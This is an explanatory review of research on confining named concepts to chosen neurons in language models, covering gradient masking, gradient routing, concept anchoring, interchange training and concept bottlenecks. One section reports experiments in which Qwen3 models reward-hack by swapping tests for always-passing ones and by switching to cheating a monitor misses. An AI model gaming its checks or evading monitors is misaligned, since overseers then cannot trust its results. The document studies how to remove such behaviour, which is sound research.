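| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Normal | Zero the gradients of all unreserved weights | Reserved only |
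| Labelled as something else | Set the reserved weights to zero | Normal | Unreserved only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |

The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, so that ablating that part later does less harm. The third covers texts that a classifier can't label with confidence, and in the experiments it also covered most of the ordinary text.

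Shilov and colleagues first tried to confine Spanish. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and in each layer reserved 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish, about 3% of each. With complete labels, all the Spanish stories were target data, a quarter of the English stories were other data, and the rest were unlabelled. They then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group to imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish text.

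When all the Spanish was labelled, deleting the reserved part of the network worked almost as well as perfect filtering. At every tested rate of missing labels, deletion left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, those 144 million tokens could update the whole network. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens. The share of unlabelled Spanish that leaked in this way was smaller in larger models. The model's English was slightly worse than with filtering.

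Spanish is a convenient target because many of its words never occur in English stories and a classifier could label it almost without error. Most topics share far more vocabulary with the surrounding text.

### Biology in Wikipedia

For biology, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using topic labels from the encyclopedia's own classifier, which makes real mistakes. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers reserved 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. They labelled a random tenth of the other articles as non-biology and left the rest unlabelled.

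Selective masking made the model worse at biology than either of two filters did. The weak filter discarded only the biology articles. The strict one also discarded articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because they often contain biology. On those related subjects, the masked model performed better than one filtered model and worse than the other.

Ablation could appear to remove a model's knowledge of biology when it merely makes typical biology words improbable everywhere. To rule this out, the researchers fitted a correction to the output scores before they measured the loss. The loss was also higher across biology tokens in general, not just on a few extreme ones.

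The assigned part was less successful at storing biology. With the strictest masks, the complete model was weak at biology even before ablation, presumably because only a small slice could learn from the labelled articles. Ordinary training would have reached the same loss with about 15% of the compute. Looser masks and larger slices improved the complete model a good deal but made the later removal of biology somewhat less thorough.

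A relearning test gives better evidence that the knowledge was not hidden elsewhere in the network. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture of biology and other articles, and counted the steps it took to match the biology performance of a model trained on everything.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
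| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the unwanted articles. The model recovered the knowledge quickly, which suggests that most of it had remained. The model trained with selective masking took as long to learn the articles as one that had never seen them.

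The selectively masked model might resist partly because it is slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models started with equal general knowledge. The masked model still matched the weakly filtered one in the number of steps, but its loss on biology fell faster at first. The researchers infer that some of the knowledge was removed only superficially.

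### Does the localisation reinforce itself?

If absorption occurs, an unlabelled Spanish story should mostly strengthen the part of the network that already handles Spanish. Shilov and colleagues checked this in the bilingual model by feeding it test stories with all masks off and measuring how large an update each story would cause, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories produced larger updates in the reserved weights than in the others, and English stories did the reverse.

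The evidence from the unreserved weights is weaker. Spanish updated them almost as much as English did, although the removal results suggest that they learned very little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that an update's direction matters as well as its size. Another possible explanation comes from the small calculation above, where every unlabelled text updates the slice and the rest by equal amounts, but the rest still learns little because the gap is closing. Updates of similar size are therefore compatible with absorption in the original sense.

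The advantage under missing labels has at least appeared in other experiments. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small feed-forward module for each topic beside the main one in every layer. Since a feed-forward layer is a sum over neurons, this is equivalent to adding a named slice of neurons. A text on a topic always updates that topic's module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network.

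When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, they let the unlabelled half update the whole model. After they removed the relevant modules, the model was as good at the unwanted topics as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. A model trained with data filtering was as good as an ordinary model after 85%. They attribute the difference to absorption, but say they don't know whether this explanation would survive direct investigation.

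### Several topics at once

Confining one named concept to a slice of a network leaves most of the network unnamed. *Gradient Routing* raises the possibility of giving many concepts their own neurons this way, but its researchers suspected that a simple attempt would increase the training loss considerably.

Roland and colleagues have tested this on a modest scale, using short children's stories in 48 topic categories and giving four of the categories their own modules. With the module for "Alien Encounters" switched on, the model was almost as good at alien stories as an ordinary model. With the module for "A Deadline or Time Limit" switched off, it did as well on deadline stories as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen deadline stories did as well on them as an ordinary model 65% of the way through, because most of what it takes to predict a children's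 story has nothing to do with deadlines.

The researchers then raised the number of named topics from 4 to 20. Performance on the remaining stories stayed roughly constant, at about 88% by the same measure. Switching a module off still had a clear effect, though slightly smaller than with four topics.

They also trained an 800-million-parameter model to keep virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in separate modules. As they scaled one module's output from zero to one, performance on its subject gradually returned and general performance stayed the same. Removing a module most harmed predictions of a small number of tokens specific to its domain. These results are better evidence that a module matches its topic than a rise in average loss, but they don't show what any single neuron in the module does.

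### Routing behaviour in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, so masking has to confine a kind of behaviour. *Gradient Routing* includes an early example in a game on a five-by-five grid, where one expert learned to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts. The researchers could see which target the player had reached in only some games, and they routed the updates from those games to the matching expert. With labels for 5% of target squares, switching to the diamond expert worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

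In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models that cheat. They freeze a trained model and add two adapters, "retain" and "forget", each a set of extra neurons in every feed-forward layer. A monitor flags some of the attempts that cheat. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, while unflagged attempts update both. Every training step also includes attempts at other tasks, which don't allow cheating. Only the retain adapter is active for these, so that it learns to work alone. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

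In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression and return it with a test of the solution. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which the monitor detected. It could also remove the rule that each number may appear only once, which the monitor did not detect. When Ward and colleagues penalized detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. With routing, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts, but after ablation it hardly cheated. The ablated model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model. A version with both adapters but no routing still cheated in roughly 22% of attempts.

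This looks like absorption, but Ward and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this case. When a model already earns its reward by replacing the test, training puts little pressure on it to do anything else, and the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training. The retain adapter therefore had few examples of them to learn from.

In some of their toy tasks, the undetected cheating did occur throughout training. In one task, the model answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and received extra reward for using filler words. The monitor did not detect one of these words, "indeed". Routing suppressed the undetected forms there too, although the researchers also penalised flagged answers in part of that training.

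For such cases Ward and colleagues distinguish two effects. The forget adapter may already make undetected cheating likely, so each example causes a smaller update everywhere. They call this inoculation, and it corresponds to the closing gap in the small calculation. They use "absorption" to mean that a smaller share of each update goes to the retain adapter. Their evidence for absorption is weak. In exploratory toy experiments, update sizes differed less between the adapters than Shilov and colleagues had found.

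In one experiment, ablation did more than remove what training had added. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating, and labelled a fifth of the cheating sessions. They then explicitly instructed the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The ablated model never cheated, whereas Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning and a version trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Apparently, either the forget adapter had taken over a tendency the model already had, or the retain adapter had learned to counteract it. Each method was trained only once, so it is hard to know how reliable this result is.

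All these methods depend on some labels being right. The blog post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tries to replace labels with directions in the model's activations or gradients that indicate unwanted behaviour. Even the gradients, which carried the most signal, were not precise enough. Absorption can make up for texts that a classifier leaves unlabelled, but routing still needs most of the labels it does assign to be correct.

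### Is biology a concept?

Biology is a concept in the broad sense, since people can recognise an article about it, but it is much larger than "bone spur" and a network carries it differently. A radiologist can read the value of a bone-spur neuron to see whether the model has detected a bone spur. The biology slice consists of a head and 64 neurons in every layer, and none of its values means "biology". Researchers identify the slice's role by deleting it and measuring what the model has lost.

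Such a slice may also be active on an article about medieval trade. The training rules don't prevent this, since nine tenths of the articles on other subjects could update the reserved weights. The experiment supports the claim that the model stored removable knowledge of biology in the slice. Calling the slice a biology detector would require a separate test of the neurons' activity.

Absorption makes the slice's boundary harder to specify. After ablation, the Wikipedia model had lost knowledge of related subjects equivalent to 38% of its training compute, compared with 7% for the weakly filtered model. It lost only 5% on general knowledge, so general weakening doesn't explain the difference. Shilov and colleagues think this happened because the slice had absorbed biology from articles about medicine and chemistry. The slice may also have absorbed some medicine and chemistry, and average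 loss on those articles can't distinguish this from the loss of biology. Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can separate subjects that overlap heavily.

When removing dangerous knowledge, it is often better for a slice to take in too much than too little, but the excess is a defect when explaining or steering a model, because the slice's name no longer accurately describes its contents. Su and colleagues had the same problem with the "San Francisco" heads they found after training, which also carried other cities.

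Selective gradient masking offers a way to separate a topic more sharply from neighbouring ones. To keep Oregon out of a slice for California, one could label texts about Oregon as other data, so that the rest of the network must learn them with the slice switched off. In the main Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues chose their labelled other data at random from the remaining articles, which gave medicine and chemistry no special protection. Assigning topics more exactly would require labels for the neighbouring topics as well as for the topic itself.

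## Can a training loss reserve chosen neurons or directions for a concept?

Gradient masks sort the training texts, whereas a loss term can constrain the chosen part of the model directly. It can train a chosen direction to respond to the concept, a chosen slice of the hidden state to control the output, or a small set of weights to predict the concept on their own.

### Anchoring a direction

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tested the first of these ideas on colours instead of text. They trained a small autoencoder to compress a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers and then reproduce the colour. The network scales these numbers into a vector z of length 1, so only its direction matters. They chose the concept "red" and assigned it the direction of the first dimension, v = (1, 0,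 0, 0).

The method needs few labels. The researchers labelled about 83 of 96,064 training examples as red, and did so unreliably on purpose, so that even pure red got the label only 8% of the time. The loss adds these terms to the ordinary reconstruction error:

| Term | Applies to | Cost at z = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | Cost at z = (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attract to the direction: 1 − z·v | Colours labelled red | 0.4 | 1.6 |
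| Repel from the direction: max(0, z·v) | All colours | 0.6 | 0 |
| Repel from the dimension: z₁² | All colours | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The repulsive terms are optional and need no labels, because they apply to every colour, including red. Only the squared term pushes colours away from both ends of the dimension, since the other is zero when z₁ is negative. A further term spreads the colours out by penalising each pair by its cosine similarity raised to the power of 100. This penalty is 0.37 for a pair with a similarity of 0.99 and almost zero at 0.9.

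Attraction and repulsion move red in opposite directions, so Fraser and Wielopolski change the strength of each during the 1,500 training steps. They could not find fixed strengths that worked well. Repulsion from the dimension starts strong and empties it. Attraction becomes dominant around step 200 and moves red into the cleared space. By step 750, repulsion has dropped to almost nothing.

### Removing red

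They then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of z that points along v while the network runs, and can be switched off again. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write and read the first number, and the network rescales the remaining numbers to length 1. The table shows how much each intervention raised the mean squared error:

| Colour | Attraction only: suppression | Attraction only: ablation | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: ablation |
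|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A network that output middle grey for pure red would have an error of 0.25, and one that output a random colour would have an average error of 0.33. The errors for red are therefore roughly what we would expect if the network had lost the information that its input was red.

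With attraction alone, ablation also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the researchers' forum report, explains that nothing had stopped the network from using the same dimension for other things. Cyan was probably at the negative end of that dimension. Suppression did not destroy cyan, presumably because the researchers' detailed formula acts only on vectors that point towards red.

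These results come from the most selective of 60 training runs for each design. Across all runs, the damage from suppression reliably followed a colour's similarity to red (R² of 0.95, standard deviation 0.02). This relationship was less consistent for ablation with repulsion (R² of 0.86, standard deviation 0.15). The two designs used networks of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repulsion.

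The colour network is also an easy case because the decoder gets all its information about a colour from those few numbers. Since z has a fixed length, if red's first number is 0.99, the others together have a length of only 0.14, which leaves little room for a second copy of red.

A transformer has many more places for a copy. Suppose researchers anchored "service" to a direction in the residual stream at layer 8. Restaurant reviews that praise the waiter could then have a large value in that direction, while later layers could still get the same information from another direction or from the word "waiter" itself. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists bypasses through residual connections and attention among its open questions, and names transformers as the most pressing next step.

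### Making the output follow a slice

Interchange intervention training applies its loss to the network's output. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) start with a small program that solves the task using named variables, and match each variable with a chosen part of the network's hidden state. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy the chosen part from the source run into the base run. The loss compares the resulting output with the program's output when the matching variable is copied in the same way.

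Their smallest example is a network that computes "a and b", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden numbers:

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b
h₂ = 0.05a + 0.50b

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. The researchers want h₁ to carry a and h₂ to carry b. The base input has a = 0 and b = 1, and the source input has a = 1 and b = 0. Copying h₁ from the source should change a to 1 and make the answer "true". But the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". When a and b are both 1 in the original input, the network relies on the small amount of b in h₁ to exceed the threshold.

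Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 (81.25%) gave the answer that the program predicts. Geiger and colleagues call this percentage the interchange intervention accuracy. One training step on the failed swap raised it to 100%, but h₁ was then about 0.50a + 0.05b. The b term was as large as before, but was now too small to change any answer. Perfect accuracy on swaps therefore shows that h₁ controls the output in the way a should, but not that h₁ carries a alone.

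Geiger and colleagues also tested the method on BERT, a 12-layer transformer. The task was to decide whether one artificial sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They assigned the hidden vector at the first sentence's verb to carry one named variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". When they used the vector at layer 6 or later, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the task and swaps, but it did worse on the task when they used earlier layers.

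In the same experiment, the researchers trained another BERT on extra sentence pairs made by exchanging verb phrases in the text. This model did the task perfectly, but its accuracy was very low when they swapped the hidden vector. It could answer correctly without keeping the relation in the chosen place, so swaps have to be tested separately.

The choice of location in the network affects the result, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) also notes in an application to patients with diabetes. Software now makes it easy to try other locations. The documentation of *pyvene* (2024), a library for interventions on neural networks, includes an example that trains the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 this way.

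### A readable slice may not control anything

A simpler loss would train a small classifier to read the concept from the chosen slice and use the classifier's error to train the network below it as well. Geiger and colleagues compared this with interchange training in an image network. Each input showed four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The label-reading loss made almost no difference to which part of the network controlled the answer. On training images, swaps worked 88.8% of the time in an ordinary network and 89.4% with the label-reading loss, compared with 99.0% with interchange training.

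Combining the two losses worked best. On test images, where digits appeared in positions they had not occupied in training, swaps worked 94.9% of the time with interchange training alone and 96.6% with both losses. The label-reading loss alone scored 20.5%, about the same as ordinary training, partly because neither of those two networks could do the basic task on the test images at all.

### A restaurant review, step by step

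For a topic like "service", nobody can write a program that computes a review's rating. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, use edited reviews instead. They copy a trained classifier that predicts star ratings, call the copy the proxy, and assign a slice of its hidden state to each of four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise.

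Suppose the training data contain these reviews:

- **Base:** "The pasta was delicious, but the waiter was rude."
- **Edited base:** "The pasta was delicious, and the waiter was charming."
- **Source:** "It was far too loud, but our server was lovely."

A training step for "service" then works as follows:

1. The original classifier reads the edited review. Its prediction is the target.
2. The proxy reads the source, and the researchers save its service slice.
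3. The proxy reads the base with the saved slice in place of its own, and predicts a rating.
4. The loss penalises the difference between this prediction and the target.

The saved slice is the proxy's only evidence that the service was good, because its input text still describes the rude waiter.

To see what this loss can detect, imagine that the rating is 3 plus the contributions of the slices. Good food or service adds 1, while bad service or too much noise subtracts 1. The base gets 3 stars and the edited review 5. Here are three possible proxies, all of which correctly give the base 3 stars:

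| How the proxy stores the opinions | Food slice of the base | Service slice from the source | Rating after the swap | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each in its own slice | +1 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| Half of the noise complaint is in the service slice | +1 | +0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Half of the service opinion is in the food slice | +0.5 | +0.5 | 4 | 5 |

In the second proxy, the copied slice also contains some of the source's complaint about noise. In the third, the base's food slice still contains part of the opinion about the rude waiter. Unlike the ordinary rating loss, this loss penalises both faults.

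The loss would not penalise a copy of the service opinion that has no effect on the rating, and a transformer almost certainly contains some such copies. For BERT, Wu and colleagues put the slices at layer 10, in the vector of a marker token at the start of the text. The vectors for "waiter" and "rude" are also present at that layer, and attention in the last two layers could retrieve the opinion from them. The loss trains those layers not to let the opinion affect the rating, but it does not push the model to erase the opinion from the word vectors.

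### Tests on CEBaB

The edited reviews come from *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for methods meant to explain a model through concepts. People rewrote 2,299 real restaurant reviews to change one concept at a time, giving 15,089 texts in all. With both versions of a review, one can measure how much the classifier's output changes when only the service changes, and compare that change with the one a method predicts. Earlier methods did badly on this test, and *CEBaB* calls the results "starkly negative".

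Wu and colleagues trained on 19,684 pairs of reviews and measured the distance between the predicted and the real change in the output, where 0 is perfect. For BERT, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74 and the proxy 0.45. They also removed parts of the loss:

| Version of the BERT proxy | Error |
|---|---|
| Full loss | 0.45 |
| Without the term that reads labels from the slices | 0.47 |
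| Without the interchange term | 0.79 |
| Original classifier with no further training | 0.80 |

Training the slices only to be readable barely changed the error from that of the original classifier. The same was true for RoBERTa and GPT-2. This is the clearest evidence in a transformer that a concept's label can be readable from a slice that doesn't control how the model responds to the concept.

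Wu and colleagues also trained a proxy with no assigned slices, which received the instruction "change service to positive" as an extra token at the end of the review. It had the same error for BERT, 0.45, so assigned slices are not necessary for predicting the effect of an edit. They do provide a known place in the network to inspect and change.

Inspecting the slices gave mixed results. For a review mentioning friendly waiters and delicious pasta, the researchers traced which words affected the rating through each slice. "Friendly" and "waiter" had the most positive effect through the service slice, but "delicious" had a positive effect there too. This may be because the source reviews only had to match on service. Restaurants with good service often have good food, so a service slice that carried some general approval would still often predict the right rating.

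Changing a slice also had side effects. Wu and colleagues replaced the food slice with one from a review that did not mention food, which should stop the food from affecting the rating. The correlation between the food label and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%. Part of the remaining correlation is legitimate, since good food tends to come with good service. But the correlations for other concepts changed as well, and they leave reducing these side effects to future work.

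The size of the slices may contribute to this. BERT's hidden vector has 768 numbers, so four slices of 192 fill it. An opinion about prices or parking must therefore share a slice with a named concept or reach the output from other words in the last two layers. Smaller slices would have left some room for other opinions, but they gave larger errors.

### A set of weights for each concept

SparseCBM, described in *Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), assigns concepts to individual weights throughout a transformer. It starts with a text classifier that has a concept bottleneck near its output, with units for concepts such as "food" and "service". In an ordinary bottleneck model, all these units depend on the same large network below them. SparseCBM gives each concept a mask of zeros and ones over that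 network's weights and predicts the concept using only the weights marked 1.

They choose the concepts in advance but let a pruning procedure find the weights. The procedure estimates how much the loss would rise if it removed certain weights, and removes those that matter least. For a single weight w, the estimated rise is approximately

½ × H × w²,

where H measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. A weight of 0.8 with a curvature of 0.1 gives a rise of 0.032, while a weight of 0.3 with a curvature of 2 gives 0.09. Pruning would therefore remove the larger weight first. With four concepts, each mask keeps at most a quarter of the weights.

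Tan and colleagues tested the method on CEBaB and on a small set of film reviews, with BERT-type and OPT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They report that the masked models match or outperform ordinary concept bottleneck models, and that larger models can lose a greater share of their weights before performance suffers. This shows that a fraction of the network is enough to recognise the concept "food" in a review.

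The method doesn't show that this fraction of the weights handles only food. The masks overlap because nothing in the training keeps them apart. Even if they didn't overlap, the service weights might also recognise food, since the method never tests one concept's weights on another.

Tan and colleagues also use the masks to correct mistakes. When the model gets a concept wrong, they edit that concept's mask and leave the weights unchanged. They drop the kept weights that matter least for the example and restore the same number of removed weights that matter most. Accuracy improved most when they exchanged 1% in each direction. This correction is more lasting than overwriting a concept unit, after which the model can still repeat the mistake on the same text. But each correction requires knowing the right answer, so the improvement partly reflects additional labelled data.

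### Where the concept can remain

All these losses allow the concept to exist outside its assigned place, although they differ in whether the model can still use it there.

| Method | What a low loss requires | What can remain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Labelled examples point in the chosen direction | Copies that the model uses |
| Anchoring with repulsion | The same, and other material mostly stays out of that direction | Copies that the model uses |
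| Interchange training | The output changes with the slice as it would with the concept | Copies that do not affect the trained output |
| SparseCBM | The chosen weights are enough to predict the concept | Other weights that are also enough |

Of these methods, interchange training most strictly requires the model to use the reserved slice, so it is the best suited to steering. To make the model treat a review as if the service had been good, one copies in the service slice from a review that praises the staff, as in training. Setting the slice to zero could have unpredictable effects, because the proxy was never trained on such a slice. To remove the concept from a prediction, it is safer to copy in a slice from a review that does not mention service.

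None of this removes the model's knowledge of the concept. In the proxy, the words "rude" and "waiter" still have vectors that later layers could learn to use again, perhaps with only a little fine-tuning. The losses described here also let labelled texts train the rest of the network, which selective gradient masking prevents, and their gradients can teach the concept to every earlier layer that feeds the chosen slice.

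## How does a concept bottleneck give a language model named neurons?

When a concept is assigned to the middle of a transformer, information about it can still reach the output by other routes. A concept bottleneck near the output leaves fewer of these routes. Concept bottlenecks work well for recognising birds, but generating text is harder because no list of concepts a person could write would determine the next word.

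*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes one design for classifying text and another for generating it. Both add a new layer after the last layer of a pretrained transformer, called the backbone. The classifier predicts from named neurons alone, while the generator also has unnamed neurons.

### Concepts and labels without annotators

The bird and x-ray models relied on human labels. Sun and colleagues automated this work for their classifier by giving ChatGPT four examples of typical features for each class in a dataset and asking for more. For negative Yelp reviews, the examples included "Overpriced" and "Unappetizing food". One request per class produced 248 concepts for Yelp reviews and 476 for DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 classes.

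The next step is to label every text for every concept. Earlier methods put each of these questions to a language model, which for DBpedia's 560,000 training texts would take about 267 million queries. Sun and colleagues used a sentence embedding model instead, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The score of concept c for text x is the product of their two vectors:

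S(x, c) = E(c) · E(x).

Scoring all of DBpedia took about 1.7 hours. A language model took almost nine hours to label just 1,000 of its texts.

These scores are rough. A review that praises low prices may get a high score for "Overpriced", since both are about price. Sun and colleagues therefore correct the scores with the class label. They keep a score only if it is positive and ChatGPT listed the concept for the text's own class, and set all others to zero. Here is how this would work, with invented scores, for a positive review that reads "A bit overpriced, but the lobster was superb":

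| Concept | Class that ChatGPT listed it for | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing flavors | Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generous portion sizes | Positive | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overpriced | Negative | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rude staff | Negative | −0.1 | 0 |

The correction raised the classifier's accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but it also changed what the neurons learn. The review complains about the price, yet its corrected label for "Overpriced" is zero. To match such labels, the neuron must stay inactive whenever a review is positive overall, so it needs information about the overall verdict. Koh and colleagues' species-wide bird labels had a similar weakness. The correction includes the answer to the main task in every concept label, which probably accounts for some of the accuracy gain.

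### Training the classifier

The concept layer multiplies the backbone's vector for a text by a matrix, which gives one activation per concept. Sun and colleagues train this layer and the backbone together to make the list of activations, a(x), resemble the list of corrected scores, S(x). The loss is

−(average over texts of Sim(a(x), S(x))),

where Sim is a variant of cosine similarity that cubes the entries first, so that large values count for more.

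They then set negative activations to zero, because it is unclear whether a negative value for "Overpriced" means that a place is cheap or that the review does not discuss prices. Finally, they train a linear predictor on the remaining activations, a⁺, with the loss

cross-entropy(W a⁺ + b, class) + λ × (α × sum of |w| + (1 − α) × ½ × sum of w²).

The sums run over all the weights w in W. With α = 0.99, the penalty consists mostly of absolute values, so it drives many weights to exactly zero and each class depends on fewer concepts. A concept's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class, so a user can list the largest contributions as the reasons for a prediction.

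To check the names, Sun and colleagues showed crowd workers the texts that activated a neuron most. The workers rated how well the name fit the texts, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a comparison model trained on a language model's labels. However, the comparison model had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, and both models scored 3.47 on film reviews.

Some examples also suggest that a neuron's name is too specific. Of the five film-review sentences that most activated the neuron named "Great chemistry between actors", two praise a single actress, so the neuron may respond to praise for acting in general.

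A user can also delete a concept from the predictor. When Sun and colleagues removed "Overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) complained about prices. The neuron had apparently also caused negative predictions for several hundred reviews that didn't complain about prices, although the separate model may have missed some complaints.

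### A second channel for everything else

The text generator has far fewer named concepts. Sun and colleagues used the datasets' classes as concepts, which gave four for AG News (world, sport, business and technology), 14 for DBpedia, and two each for Yelp and film reviews. Four numbers cannot determine the next word of a news story, so unnamed neurons, trained without concept labels, carry the other information needed. Gao and colleagues classify this design as a hybrid bottleneck.

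Suppose the prompt is "After a late goal, the". The model processes it in four steps:

1. The backbone, Llama 3 8B, turns the prompt into a hidden vector at the last position.
2. The concept layer multiplies this vector by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. This gives, say, 10 for "sport" and 0 for the other three concepts.
3. The unsupervised layer multiplies the same vector by another matrix, which gives the unnamed activations.
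4. The final layer multiplies both lists by its weights and adds up the results for each token. The sum is the token's score, or logit.

The table uses invented weights and only three possible tokens. The "sport" neuron has a weight of 0.05 on "team", and the "business" neuron has a weight of 0.05 on "company".

| Next token | From the unsupervised channel | From "sport" at 10 | Logit | Probability | Logit with "business" at 100 and "sport" at 0 |
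|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| team | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 45% | 1.0 |
| company | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 33% | 6.2 |
| minister | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 22% | 0.8 |

Without the "sport" neuron, "company" would be the most likely token. Steering the model by setting the "business" neuron to 100 raises the probability of "company" to 99% (last column).

A named neuron always promotes the same tokens in the same proportions. It can make "team" and "goal" more likely, but the information about which of them fits the grammar at a given point in the sentence has to come from the unsupervised channel.

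### Keeping the topic out of the unnamed neurons

The probabilities would be the same if the unsupervised channel contributed 1.5 to "team" and the "sport" neuron had a weight of zero. The neuron would still detect sport perfectly, but setting it to 100 would not change the predictions.

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues add an adversary, a linear classifier that tries to read the topic from the unnamed neurons. They train the classifier to succeed and the unsupervised layer to make it fail. The full loss is

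L = L_c + L_t + L_d + L_e + λR(W).

| Term | Formula for one example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss, L_c | −log(probability that the named neurons give the correct concept) | Make the named neurons match their labels |
| Token loss, L_t | −log(probability of the correct next token) | Predict text |
| Detection loss, L_d | −log(p for the correct concept) | Train the adversary to read the topic |
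| Negative entropy loss, L_e | Sum of p × log p over all concepts | Train the unsupervised layer to hide the topic |
| Penalty, λR(W) | The classifier's penalty, applied to the weights from named neurons to tokens | Link each named neuron to few tokens |

Here p is the probability that the adversary assigns to a concept. If it assigns 0.7 to sport and 0.1 to each of the other three topics, the negative entropy loss is −0.94. The loss is lowest, at −1.39, when every topic gets 0.25. The unsupervised layer therefore learns to produce activations from which the adversary can't predict the topic. After training, the researchers discard the adversary.

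The penalty R(W) applies only to the named neurons' weights, so training slightly favors sending topic information through the unnamed neurons, which is another reason to use the adversary.

A linear adversary can miss information that the final layer is still able to use, even though that layer is linear too. For example, imagine two unnamed neurons and four equally common situations:

| Topic | Activations of the two unnamed neurons | Token with the highest logit |
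|---|---|---|
| Sport | (1, 1) | goal |
| Sport | (−1, −1) | team |
| Business | (1, −1) | profit |
| Business | (−1, 1) | company |

Each token's weights are the pair of numbers in its row, so its logit is 2 in its own situation and 0 or −2 in the others. The activations for each topic average to (0, 0), and a linear classifier trained on them can do no better than give each topic a probability of 0.5. The negative entropy loss is therefore at its minimum, even though the unnamed neurons give the highest logit to a word on the right topic every time.

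Sun and colleagues judged the adversarial training by how well the named neurons steer the model. They did not test whether a stronger classifier could predict the topic from the channel after training.

### Detection and steering

For detection, they counted how often the named neuron with the highest activation matched the text's label. As a comparison, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to classify the texts directly. For steering, they gave the model no prompt, set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, and had it generate 100 tokens. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class.

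| Dataset (number of concepts) | Detection: full method | Detection: no adversary | Detection: fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | Steering: full method | Steering: no adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 96.38% | 96.76% | 96.92% | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp (2) | 98.55% | 98.30% | 98.51% | 95% | 69% |
| AG News (4) | 94.39% | 94.18% | 94.93% | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (14) | 99.24% | 99.34% | 99.19% | 76% | 21% |

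The adversary hardly affected detection but greatly improved steering. On DBpedia, the model without it recognised the topic 99% of the time but wrote on the chosen topic only 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues saw the same gap in the restaurant-review proxy they trained without swaps.

Sun and colleagues describe steering without the adversary as close to random. That fits the results on film reviews, where chance would be about 50%. But random text that fell evenly into the classes would succeed only 25% of the time on AG News and 7% on DBpedia. Steering beat those rates, so the named neurons had some influence on both datasets even without the adversary.

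Steering also worked with other backbones, though less evenly. With Llama 2 13B, success ranged from 86% to 93%. With Mistral 7B, it was 62% on AG News and 82% to 85% on the other datasets.

The fine-tuned Llama has no steering score in this comparison, although researchers have steered ordinary models by changing heads they located after training. The results show that the adversary matters within this design, but not that named neurons steer better than those methods would.

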